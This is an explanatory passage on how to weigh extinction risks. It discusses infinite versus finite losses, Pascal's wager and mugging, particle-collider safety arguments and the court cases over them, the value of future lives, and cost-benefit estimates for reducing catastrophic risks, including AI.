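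EV = p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × v = −∞

for every *p* above zero, however small *p* is and however large *v* is. The table compares this with Pamlin and Armstrong's finite figure.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss if extinction costs $84 sextillion | Expected loss if extinction is an infinite loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $84 quintillion | infinite |
| 1 in 2,000 | $42 quintillion | infinite |
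| 1 in a trillion | $84 billion | infinite |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | less than a thousandth of a cent | infinite |
| zero | nothing | nothing |

With the finite figure, halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth $42 quintillion. If the loss is infinite, the benefit cannot be calculated, because that would mean subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no defined result. The benefit of cutting the risk to 1 in 10³⁰ cannot be calculated either, even though that would solve the problem for any practical purpose.

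Only the bottom row is different, and no policy can achieve it. A world that gave up technology entirely would still face asteroids and volcanic eruptions, so its chance of extinction would stay above zero. Its expected value would still be minus infinity, the same as if it had done nothing to limit technology.

### Pascal's wager

Philosophers know these difficulties from an argument Blaise Pascal made in the seventeenth century. He argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that God exists. A believer gains eternal happiness, which is infinitely valuable, if God exists, and loses only a few finite pleasures if not. Any chance that God exists, however small, then makes belief the better bet. The argument about technology has the same structure, with an infinite loss in place of the infinite reward and the sacrifices that safety measures require in place of the lost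 pleasures.

Rendall (2017), in the draft workshop paper *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same reasoning in climate economics. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 climate studies and warned of a small but significant chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming. He argued that such an outcome might dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if it was unlikely. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that anyone who accepted this would probably "drown in a sea of anxiety" about an endless number of infinitely bad outcomes.

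Rendall observes that this kind of reasoning seems to have the advantage of requiring only possibilities, not probabilities. That would be very useful for premise 1, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that technology will end humanity. But ignoring probabilities also causes the problems with this reasoning.

The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that if trying to believe in God has infinite expected value, then so does almost anything else. A person who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger might still end up believing, and even a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. The same is true of leaving the choice to chance, which decision theorists call a mixed strategy. Tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads has an expected value of ½ × ∞, which is still infinite and so no worse than believing for certain.

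Whereas Pascal's infinite reward makes any plan that might succeed as good as the best plan, an infinite loss makes any plan that might fail as bad as the worst. Suppose that a treaty would remove all risk of extinction. Refusing to sign it would have an expected value of minus infinity. So would tossing a coin to decide, and so would signing it if there were a one in a billion chance that a later government would withdraw.

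Pascal's argument also faces the "many gods" objection. A jealous god might punish people for believing in a rival, so belief carries a chance of infinite loss as well as infinite gain. The philosopher Neil Manson makes a similar point about precaution. In his example, which Rendall reports, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions might conceivably cause a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist governments and a nuclear war. Banning a technology might do the same, especially if states had to enforce the ban against one another.

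If both the ban and its absence could end humanity, each has an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation cannot rank them. If survival also counts as an infinite gain, each option has a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss, so its expected value is undefined. Manson's chain of events is far-fetched, but the infinite-loss version of the argument gives no reason to weight it less than a likely one.

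### Two ways to repair the ranking

Someone who wants to keep treating extinction as an infinite loss can change the rule for making decisions. If two policies could both lead to extinction, one possible rule is to choose the one with the lower chance of it, and to consider ordinary costs and benefits only if the chances are equal.

This rule ranks the rows of the table correctly. It also answers Hájek's objection, because signing the treaty for certain leaves a lower chance of extinction than tossing a coin to decide, and it answers Manson's, because it compares the chances of extinction with and without a ban. If extinction has a 2% chance without a ban, the rule favours a ban that would lower the chance to 1%, but not one that would raise it to 3%.

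The other possibility is to use relative utilities, which measure outcomes as fractions of one another. Let the loss from extinction be the unit. Any ordinary loss is zero as a fraction of an infinite one, so ordinary outcomes count as 0 and extinction as −1. The expected value of a policy is then

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p

With relative utilities, a policy with half the chance of extinction is half as bad. They also let us compare different catastrophes, which we cannot do by comparing probabilities alone. If a permanent worldwide tyranny were also an infinite loss, but half as bad as extinction, it would count as −0.5 to extinction's −1, and a 2% chance of it would be as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

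Both repairs restore a form of premise 3, but they have a serious drawback. Under either one, ordinary benefits can break a tie but can never outweigh an increase in the chance of extinction, however small. Suppose a new medicine would save a million lives but raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰. Both rules would forbid it, even though, with eight billion people alive, the added risk amounts to less than a billionth of a billionth of one expected death.

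The repairs also change what "everything possible" means. The aim has to be to minimize the total chance of extinction from all causes, including the effects of the safety measures. That might require a worldwide ban on some technology or rule one out. To decide which, we have to estimate the probabilities that an infinite loss seemed to make unnecessary.

### Why the loss is probably finite

Rendall avoids these problems by denying that the loss is infinite. He thinks extinction would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history, but still a finite loss, and that Weitzman meant no more than this. If the loss is finite, probabilities matter again. Cutting emissions and increasing them might both impoverish the world permanently, but increasing them is much more likely to do so, which is enough to decide between them.

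Rendall gives little argument that the loss is finite, but even the largest estimates of what extinction would destroy are finite. Pamlin and Armstrong quote Bostrom's estimate of at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, which assumes that future minds will run mainly on computers. The total would be infinite only if the future never ended, if it held infinitely many people, or if each human life had infinite value. But if each life had infinite value, extinction would be no worse than a single death, since both losses would be infinite.

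A finite loss can still justify caution when experts disagree, as Rendall shows with an example about insurance. Suppose that one adviser puts the chance that a house will burn down this year at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the more reassuring adviser has a 60% chance of being right. Insurance worth $500,000 after a fire then has an expected value of

0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500 = $230

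If the policy costs $200, the owner should buy it, even though the reassuring adviser is probably right and would advise against it. The calculation works only because the payout is finite. With an infinite payout, the owner would buy the policy at any price, and every other policy as well.

Rendall does not think that treating the loss as finite removes every strange case. Television signals might attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or save it from something else, and the two chances are unlikely to cancel exactly. He says people should not dismiss even this question out of hand. For most actions, though, he sees no more reason to fear acting than to fear holding back. He would apply Jonas's rule of giving priority to the worse forecast only to a few dangers with a well-understood mechanism, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change.

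### The particle colliders

In the late 1990s physicists had to consider what to do about a minute chance of total destruction. The Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which brings atomic nuclei close to the speed of light and smashes them together. The European laboratory CERN later built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe three ways in which critics feared such machines might destroy the world:

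- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision could then create a bubble of lower-energy space that expanded at the speed of light and left nowhere fit for life.
- **Strangelets.** Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter contains a third kind, and might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small, negatively charged lump of it would attract nuclei and convert them, and might grow until it had converted the whole Earth.
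- **Black holes.** The LHC might create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had ever observed a black hole evaporating.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) lists five unlikely things that would all have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. Stable strange matter has to exist, it has to be stable in negatively charged lumps, the collider has to be able to make such lumps, a lump has to survive the collisions that slow it down, and it then has to fuse with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, says physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing.

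Physicists also looked for evidence in space, where the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. But cosmic rays strike matter that is nearly at rest, so anything they create flies off at great speed and might pass through the Moon harmlessly. Two beams that collide head-on, however, can leave their products almost stationary.

A group at CERN therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow any strangelets they made, forming stars would absorb them, and those stars would then explode. The group used the number of exploding stars astronomers see to calculate that ten years of operation at RHIC had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. A panel Brookhaven appointed used the survival of the Moon instead. Its limits on the risk ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on how cautious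 the assumptions were.

These figures are upper bounds on the risk. If the risk were any greater, astronomers should have seen its effects. The true risk could be much smaller, and if current theory is right, it is zero.

### A small bound and a large population

The CERN group called its result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and added that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent showed that the second claim does not follow from the first, because a bound of 1 in 50 million over ten years is 1 in 500 million per year, which over 500 million years no longer excludes a high probability of destruction. The Brookhaven panel made a similar mistake. In the first version of its paper, it claimed "a comfortable margin of error" for several bounds, one of which was about 1 in 10,000. The panel withdrew the claim after Kent objected, but Kent believes that the American government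 had approved the experiments partly because of the original paper. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, records that the panel considered a strangelet disaster "firmly excluded" by theory and saw no reason to delay.

Kent's main argument is a multiplication. The world's population was then about six billion, so a risk of 1 in 50 million would mean

6,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

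The panel's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also thinks a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths. By this reasoning, the bound alone was not good enough. The head of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

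The multiplication is sound if people remember that it starts from an upper bound. The result is the largest number of expected deaths that the astronomical evidence allows, and the true number may be zero. Kent objects to people who said the astronomical bounds were enough by themselves. He does not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he leaves open whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient on their own.

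To find a better standard, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which reject a risk above about one in a million per year of an accident that would kill around five people. Applied consistently to an accident that would kill everyone, the rules would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count too, Kent calculates that the loss might be 10¹⁷ lives, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. He admits that such standards might delay or prevent some experiments, and that a discovery in physics might also save many future lives.

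All of this depends on treating the loss as finite. With an infinite loss, bounds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10²² would both give an infinite expected loss. Kent would have had no reason to ask for a better bound, and the physicists could not have reassured anyone by finding one.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A calculation that gives a very small probability can still contain a mistake. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson mentions a physicist who said the probability of a disaster at the LHC was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the probability that the calculation is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

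Ord and colleagues express this in a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates only the probability of *X* if *A* is true, written P(X|A). The probability that people need for a decision is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those last two numbers gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

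A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Researchers do not retract every flawed paper, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher, though it may differ between medicine and physics.

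"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The CERN group's argument about exploding stars needed around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, far greater than the 1 in 50 million probability it was meant to establish.

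The argument from cosmic rays was flawed because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, which made it subject to the problem of observation selection described in the previous section. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. They recalculated the risk from accelerators using estimates of when planets formed, and found it was below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but the experts who approved the collider had not noticed it.

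Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without an argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

The weak point, as they acknowledge, is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof of safety only removes one reason for thinking the machine safe, and the disaster still needs everything on Kent's list to be true. In their first example, if that chance were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would stay at one in a billion. The formula therefore shows that a report's tiny probability cannot be taken at face value, but it does not provide a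 better estimate.

A claim that something is safe is stronger when independent arguments support it, because all of them would have to fail for the claim to be wrong. The main study of black holes at the LHC used three such arguments. Several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes would evaporate quickly. If they did not, they would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. If they could, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see.

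If the loss is infinite, the formula gives every experiment, and every other action, an infinite expected loss. Even if a report concludes that a disaster is impossible, so that P(X|A) is zero, the report might be mistaken, so P(X) stays above zero. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. This works if the losses are finite, but two infinite losses do not cancel.

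### The case in court

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in law (Arvidsson, 2023), describes the case, *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, in detail. The two men sued CERN, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, an American physics laboratory. They claimed that strangelets, black holes or magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole) could destroy the Earth, and asked for four to six months to examine a new safety report.

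The plaintiffs' main legal argument relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before going ahead. In September 2008 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, finding that the US government's share of the LHC's funding and control was too small to count as a major federal action. The plaintiffs had also invoked European statements of the precautionary principle, but the court held that these did not bind the United States.

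Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010 for a different reason. The appeal court held that he lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because his speculative fear of "potential adverse consequences" did not amount to a "credible threat of harm". The court added that the American government did not control the LHC, so an order against the government would not have stopped the experiments.

Critics also went to court in Switzerland and Germany and to the European Court of Human Rights, but according to Arvidsson no court ruled on the merits. The Swiss case reportedly failed because CERN has legal immunity there. Germany's Constitutional Court said in 2010 that a plaintiff must at least try to rebut the majority view with scientific arguments. The rulings are therefore not evidence that any court found the LHC safe, or that any considered an infinite loss and rejected it. But the American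 appeal court set a minimum probability by requiring a credible threat, and the infinite-loss version of the argument cannot allow such a minimum.

Drawing on an article by Johnson, Arvidsson also discusses what would happen if a judge tried to weigh an infinite loss. Johnson calculates the expected loss by multiplying the probability of disaster by the size of the loss. If the probability is exactly zero, Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero, and there is no case for an injunction. If the probability is one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite, and no scientific benefit could justify the experiment. The case would depend on whether the risk was exactly zero or only almost zero, and no expert could prove which.

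This gives the defenders of an experiment a strong reason to say a disaster is impossible. Johnson found that three successive reports on the LHC described the risk first as insignificant, then as inconceivable, and finally as impossible. William Leiss, another writer on risk, concludes that anyone who accepts that the loss would be infinite and still wants to run the LHC has to presume there is no risk at all.

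Arvidsson thinks it makes more sense to stop treating the loss as infinite, as Johnson himself does later in the article to get usable results. He argues that some experiments should go ahead even if the chance of catastrophe is above zero. The physicist Francesco Calogero, for example, would probably approve a worthwhile experiment if reliably guaranteed that the annual risk was below one in a trillion. But courts would struggle with finite numbers too, because nobody knows the probability and nobody agrees on the value of humanity's future. Arvidsson therefore proposes that reviewers judge how reliable a safety assessment is by looking for gaps in the theory, mistakes in the work, and bias or carelessness among the scientists and their institutions. This would avoid the infinite loss, though reviewers would still have to decide how much unreliability is too much.

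### Kent's return to the question

Looking back on the dispute after a quarter of a century, Kent (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that people should weigh a risk by its impact as well as its probability. This time he uses a bound of 1 in 50,000, which allows about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, or very roughly 10 trillion if future lives count. He thinks the reassurances physicists gave at the time would meet much stronger resistance today, and he credits research centres on existential risk with the change.

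Kent also warns about his own kind of argument. Researchers have described a problem called "Pascal's mugging", in which many claims, each with a tiny probability and an enormous payoff or loss, compete to determine a decision. Kent says people should not be too impressed by a large expected loss until they have a lower bound on its probability, an upper bound on its impact, and a survey of other dangers that might be just as serious. An infinite loss has no upper bound, so it could never meet the second condition. Kent applies these conditions to his own proposal for more research into physics beyond quantum theory, which he thinks might one day make computers and artificial intelligence much more powerful, and admits he has no definitive answers.

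## How much a very large finite loss justifies

If extinction is a finite loss, premise 3 becomes the rule that people should take any measure whose expected benefit exceeds what they must give up for it. Some philosophers think the loss is so large that even this weaker rule would require people to give almost everything they could. Whether they are right depends largely on how long humanity would last if it survived the present dangers, and on how much a given effort can reduce the risk of extinction.

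### The number of possible future lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with one that kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Bostrom put numbers on this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people lived on it at any one time, each for about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, roughly three times as many as Pamlin and Armstrong assumed. Suppose that some measure lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million. The expected number of lives it saves is

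10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

"Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", a 2013 paper by Nick Bostrom, estimates that the Earth could support at least 10 quadrillion (10^16) future human lives. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a policy certain to save a million people. Bostrom considered the estimate conservative because it leaves out settlement beyond the Earth and minds that run on computers.

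From such figures he derived the rule that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this "maxipok" and offered it only as a rule of thumb. But in an earlier paper, which the research organisation Forethought quotes in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he had written that utilitarians of a certain kind should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

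Maxipok ignores differences between OK outcomes. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) give a counterexample in *Against Maxipok*. Suppose that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also make authoritarian rule permanent and reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If a free future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 95 under the world government and 99 under the status quo, yet maxipok favours the world government.

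The count also includes people who would never be born, and many people deny that their absence is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody suffers by never being born. Extinction would still be terrible on this view because it would kill everyone alive, but the loss would be about eight billion lives instead of 10¹⁶.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

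Bostrom's calculation gives great weight to reductions in risk that are too small to detect. A charity might claim that its leaflets lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁴. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that would save 100 lives on average, and no experiment could prove the charity wrong.

Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough gain to any certain benefit, however good. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit on how much value an outcome can have. The standard example is Pascal's mugging. In a dialogue Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is still 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance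 was lower, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

Any rule for refusing such offers has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks like an excellent bargain, because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of one percent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

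Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a "reckless" theory, the final ticket is worth taking. Under a "timid" theory, some exchange along the way is not worth making, even though it offers a vastly greater reward for a tiny extra risk. Under a "non-transitive" theory, every exchange can be worth making without the last ticket being better than the first. Tomi Francis, summarising the paper, writes that it would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

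One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a billion. But a thousand experiments might each carry a 1 in 10 billion risk of disaster. Someone following this rule would ignore each risk, although together they come to about 1 in 10 million. Another way is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Near the upper limit, even enormous further gains add almost nothing. When things are already close to the lower limit, this approach implies that people should accept an almost certain and enormous worsening in exchange for a slight chance of escape.

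A ceiling on the world's total value also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts, because the worth of another happy life depends on how close the total already is to the ceiling. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argues that people who avoid fanaticism may have to consider how well life went in ancient India before choosing between two policies today. Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is more plausible than these consequences.

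In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead regards decision theory as a tool that fails when the values are huge. He thinks people can put it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. This is a reasonable response to the mugger, but it leaves open which cases are too extreme for decision theory.

A serious effort to reduce existential risk need not rely on a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss. It depends on how much the measure changes the probability of catastrophe. One small donation may change it by an amount too small to estimate, but a large government programme might change it by a tenth of a percentage point, and people routinely buy insurance against risks of that size. Someone who rejects fanaticism can therefore still support the programme, but cannot claim that the stakes justify any measure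 with any chance of helping.

### Thorstad's challenge

Bostrom's count assumes that if humanity avoids a catastrophe now, it is likely to have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this assumption fits badly with the belief that the risk is high. He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century brings the same risk *r* of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

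V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people remove this century's risk completely but leave later risks unchanged. The present century contributes its full value *v*, the next contributes *v*(1 − r), and so on, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

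v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v

The gain is one century's worth of value, whatever the risk was. If the risk was 20%, people have prevented a one in five chance of losing a future worth five centuries, including this one. If it was 1%, they have prevented a one in a hundred chance of losing a future worth a hundred centuries. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent but also shortens the future that prevention saves, and the two effects cancel exactly.

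Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points gains half a century's value if the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth if it is 20%. The more dangerous technology is in every century, the less future there is to lose, so Premises 1 and 2 support each other less than they seem to.

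A century of human life is still worth a great deal. But a measure that removed a trillionth of the risk would gain only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks it might be better to lift several people out of poverty.

He then changes the assumptions to see whether the value of prevention becomes astronomical. Future centuries may be worth more than this one because more people will live in them, and live better. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, counting this century as the first, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half of this century's value when the risk is 20% per century. If value grows with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5 times this century's value. At a risk of 0.2%, the two gains are 50 and 49,950 times this century's value, so growth makes prevention more valuable, especially when risk is low.

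Lasting institutions might also reduce the risk in every future century. Permanently cutting a constant risk of 20% per century to 18% would still gain only five-ninths of a century's value, and cutting it to 2% would gain 45 centuries' value.

### Whether the danger will pass

The most important assumption is that the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they acquire the power to destroy themselves. Some perish, and others learn to control their technology and become safe. If humanity is in such a period, getting through it would secure a long future.

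In Thorstad's version, the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level. If *V*ₛ is the value of the future after the drop, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹Vₛ

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century's value. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be very large. The table gives the gain, in centuries of value, from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

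| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The gain from reducing the risk now is large only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

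Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its power. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen, and that the foreseeable improvements are too small. For example, a united world would have more reason than a single country to prevent extinction, because it would count everyone's interests. But a country with 5% of the world's population already counts a twentieth of those interests, so unity could make prevention at most twenty times as important. Some economists expect richer societies to spend enough on safety to end the danger, but this argument depends on how growth affects risk.

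Others hope to protect humanity by settling other planets. Settlements would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a machine that had taken control of the Earth, or against people determined to spread an engineered disease.

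He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced artificial intelligence might end the danger, perhaps by putting a single authority in charge of preventing catastrophes. This omission is significant because artificial intelligence accounts for most of Ord's estimate of the total risk.

Defenders of Bostrom's position can also reply without proving that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will stay high for two centuries and then fall to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that it will never fall. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 160 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, or about 16 centuries on average. In this example, Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils reduce the value of prevention by a factor of ten but do not make it small.

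The reply is strong, but it brings back the problem of fanaticism. A 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century would add about 160 centuries to the average. A smaller chance of an even safer future could add more, until the result depended mostly on the least likely assumption. If the risk fell fast enough to leave a chance of surviving for ever, the future would have infinite value in the model. Someone who does not want the decision to rest on such assumptions needs a reason for prevention that holds even if the future is short.

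### Counting only people now alive

Governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and they do it without counting future generations. They use a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what a particular person's life is worth. Economists estimate it from surveys, from the prices people pay for products such as smoke alarms, and from the extra wages employers pay for dangerous work.

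The economist Charles Jones applies this figure to extinction. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a person who faces a 1% risk of death should be willing to pay

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to remove it. This is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. But it is a single payment for the rest of a person's life, so it could be spread out. Over 20 years it would come to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of that share.

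People would probably pay less than $100,000 to remove a 1% risk. The surveys and wage studies usually concern risks of about 1 in 10,000, which are a hundred times smaller, and each further dollar matters more to people as they give up more of their income. A measure that removes only half the risk is worth half as much.

### An estimate for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate both the risk of catastrophe and the cost of reducing it. They consider only disasters that would kill at least five billion people, far above the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe. They combine Ord's figures for artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics with his estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years. Together these give about a 17% chance of such a disaster in a century, or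 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then list measures the American government could take. It could develop better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and fund AI safety research. They expect all the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

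With a population of 330 million, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, and they discount it at 7% a year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

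The package passes the test even with these cautious assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley admit that they cannot fully defend it. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what people know about this one, and think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That would be only a thirtieth of the risk if the true figure were 1.85% a decade, but all of it if the true figure were 0.06%.

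Part of the case does not depend on such guesses. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad occur about once a century, reducing their annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures against pandemics would cost.

Shulman and Thornley think their argument is a better guide for democratic governments than Bostrom's, which they say "overshoots". A government that counted every possible future life might build underground colonies, pay scientists not to work on slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would not accept this for long. Shulman and Thornley also think the extra spending would reduce existential risk only a little further, because a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already have funded the most effective measures.

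The main exception is refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These would save hardly anyone now alive but might save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much they care about that future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

### Jones's model of AI risk

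Jones asks what share of GDP people should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence, assuming that somebody will develop it. In his model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, extinction happens with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

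where *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best choice is to spend until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption.

Jones's main assumptions are that the risk is 1% without any spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Valuing a life at $10 million, he calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, though the result changes with the assumptions.

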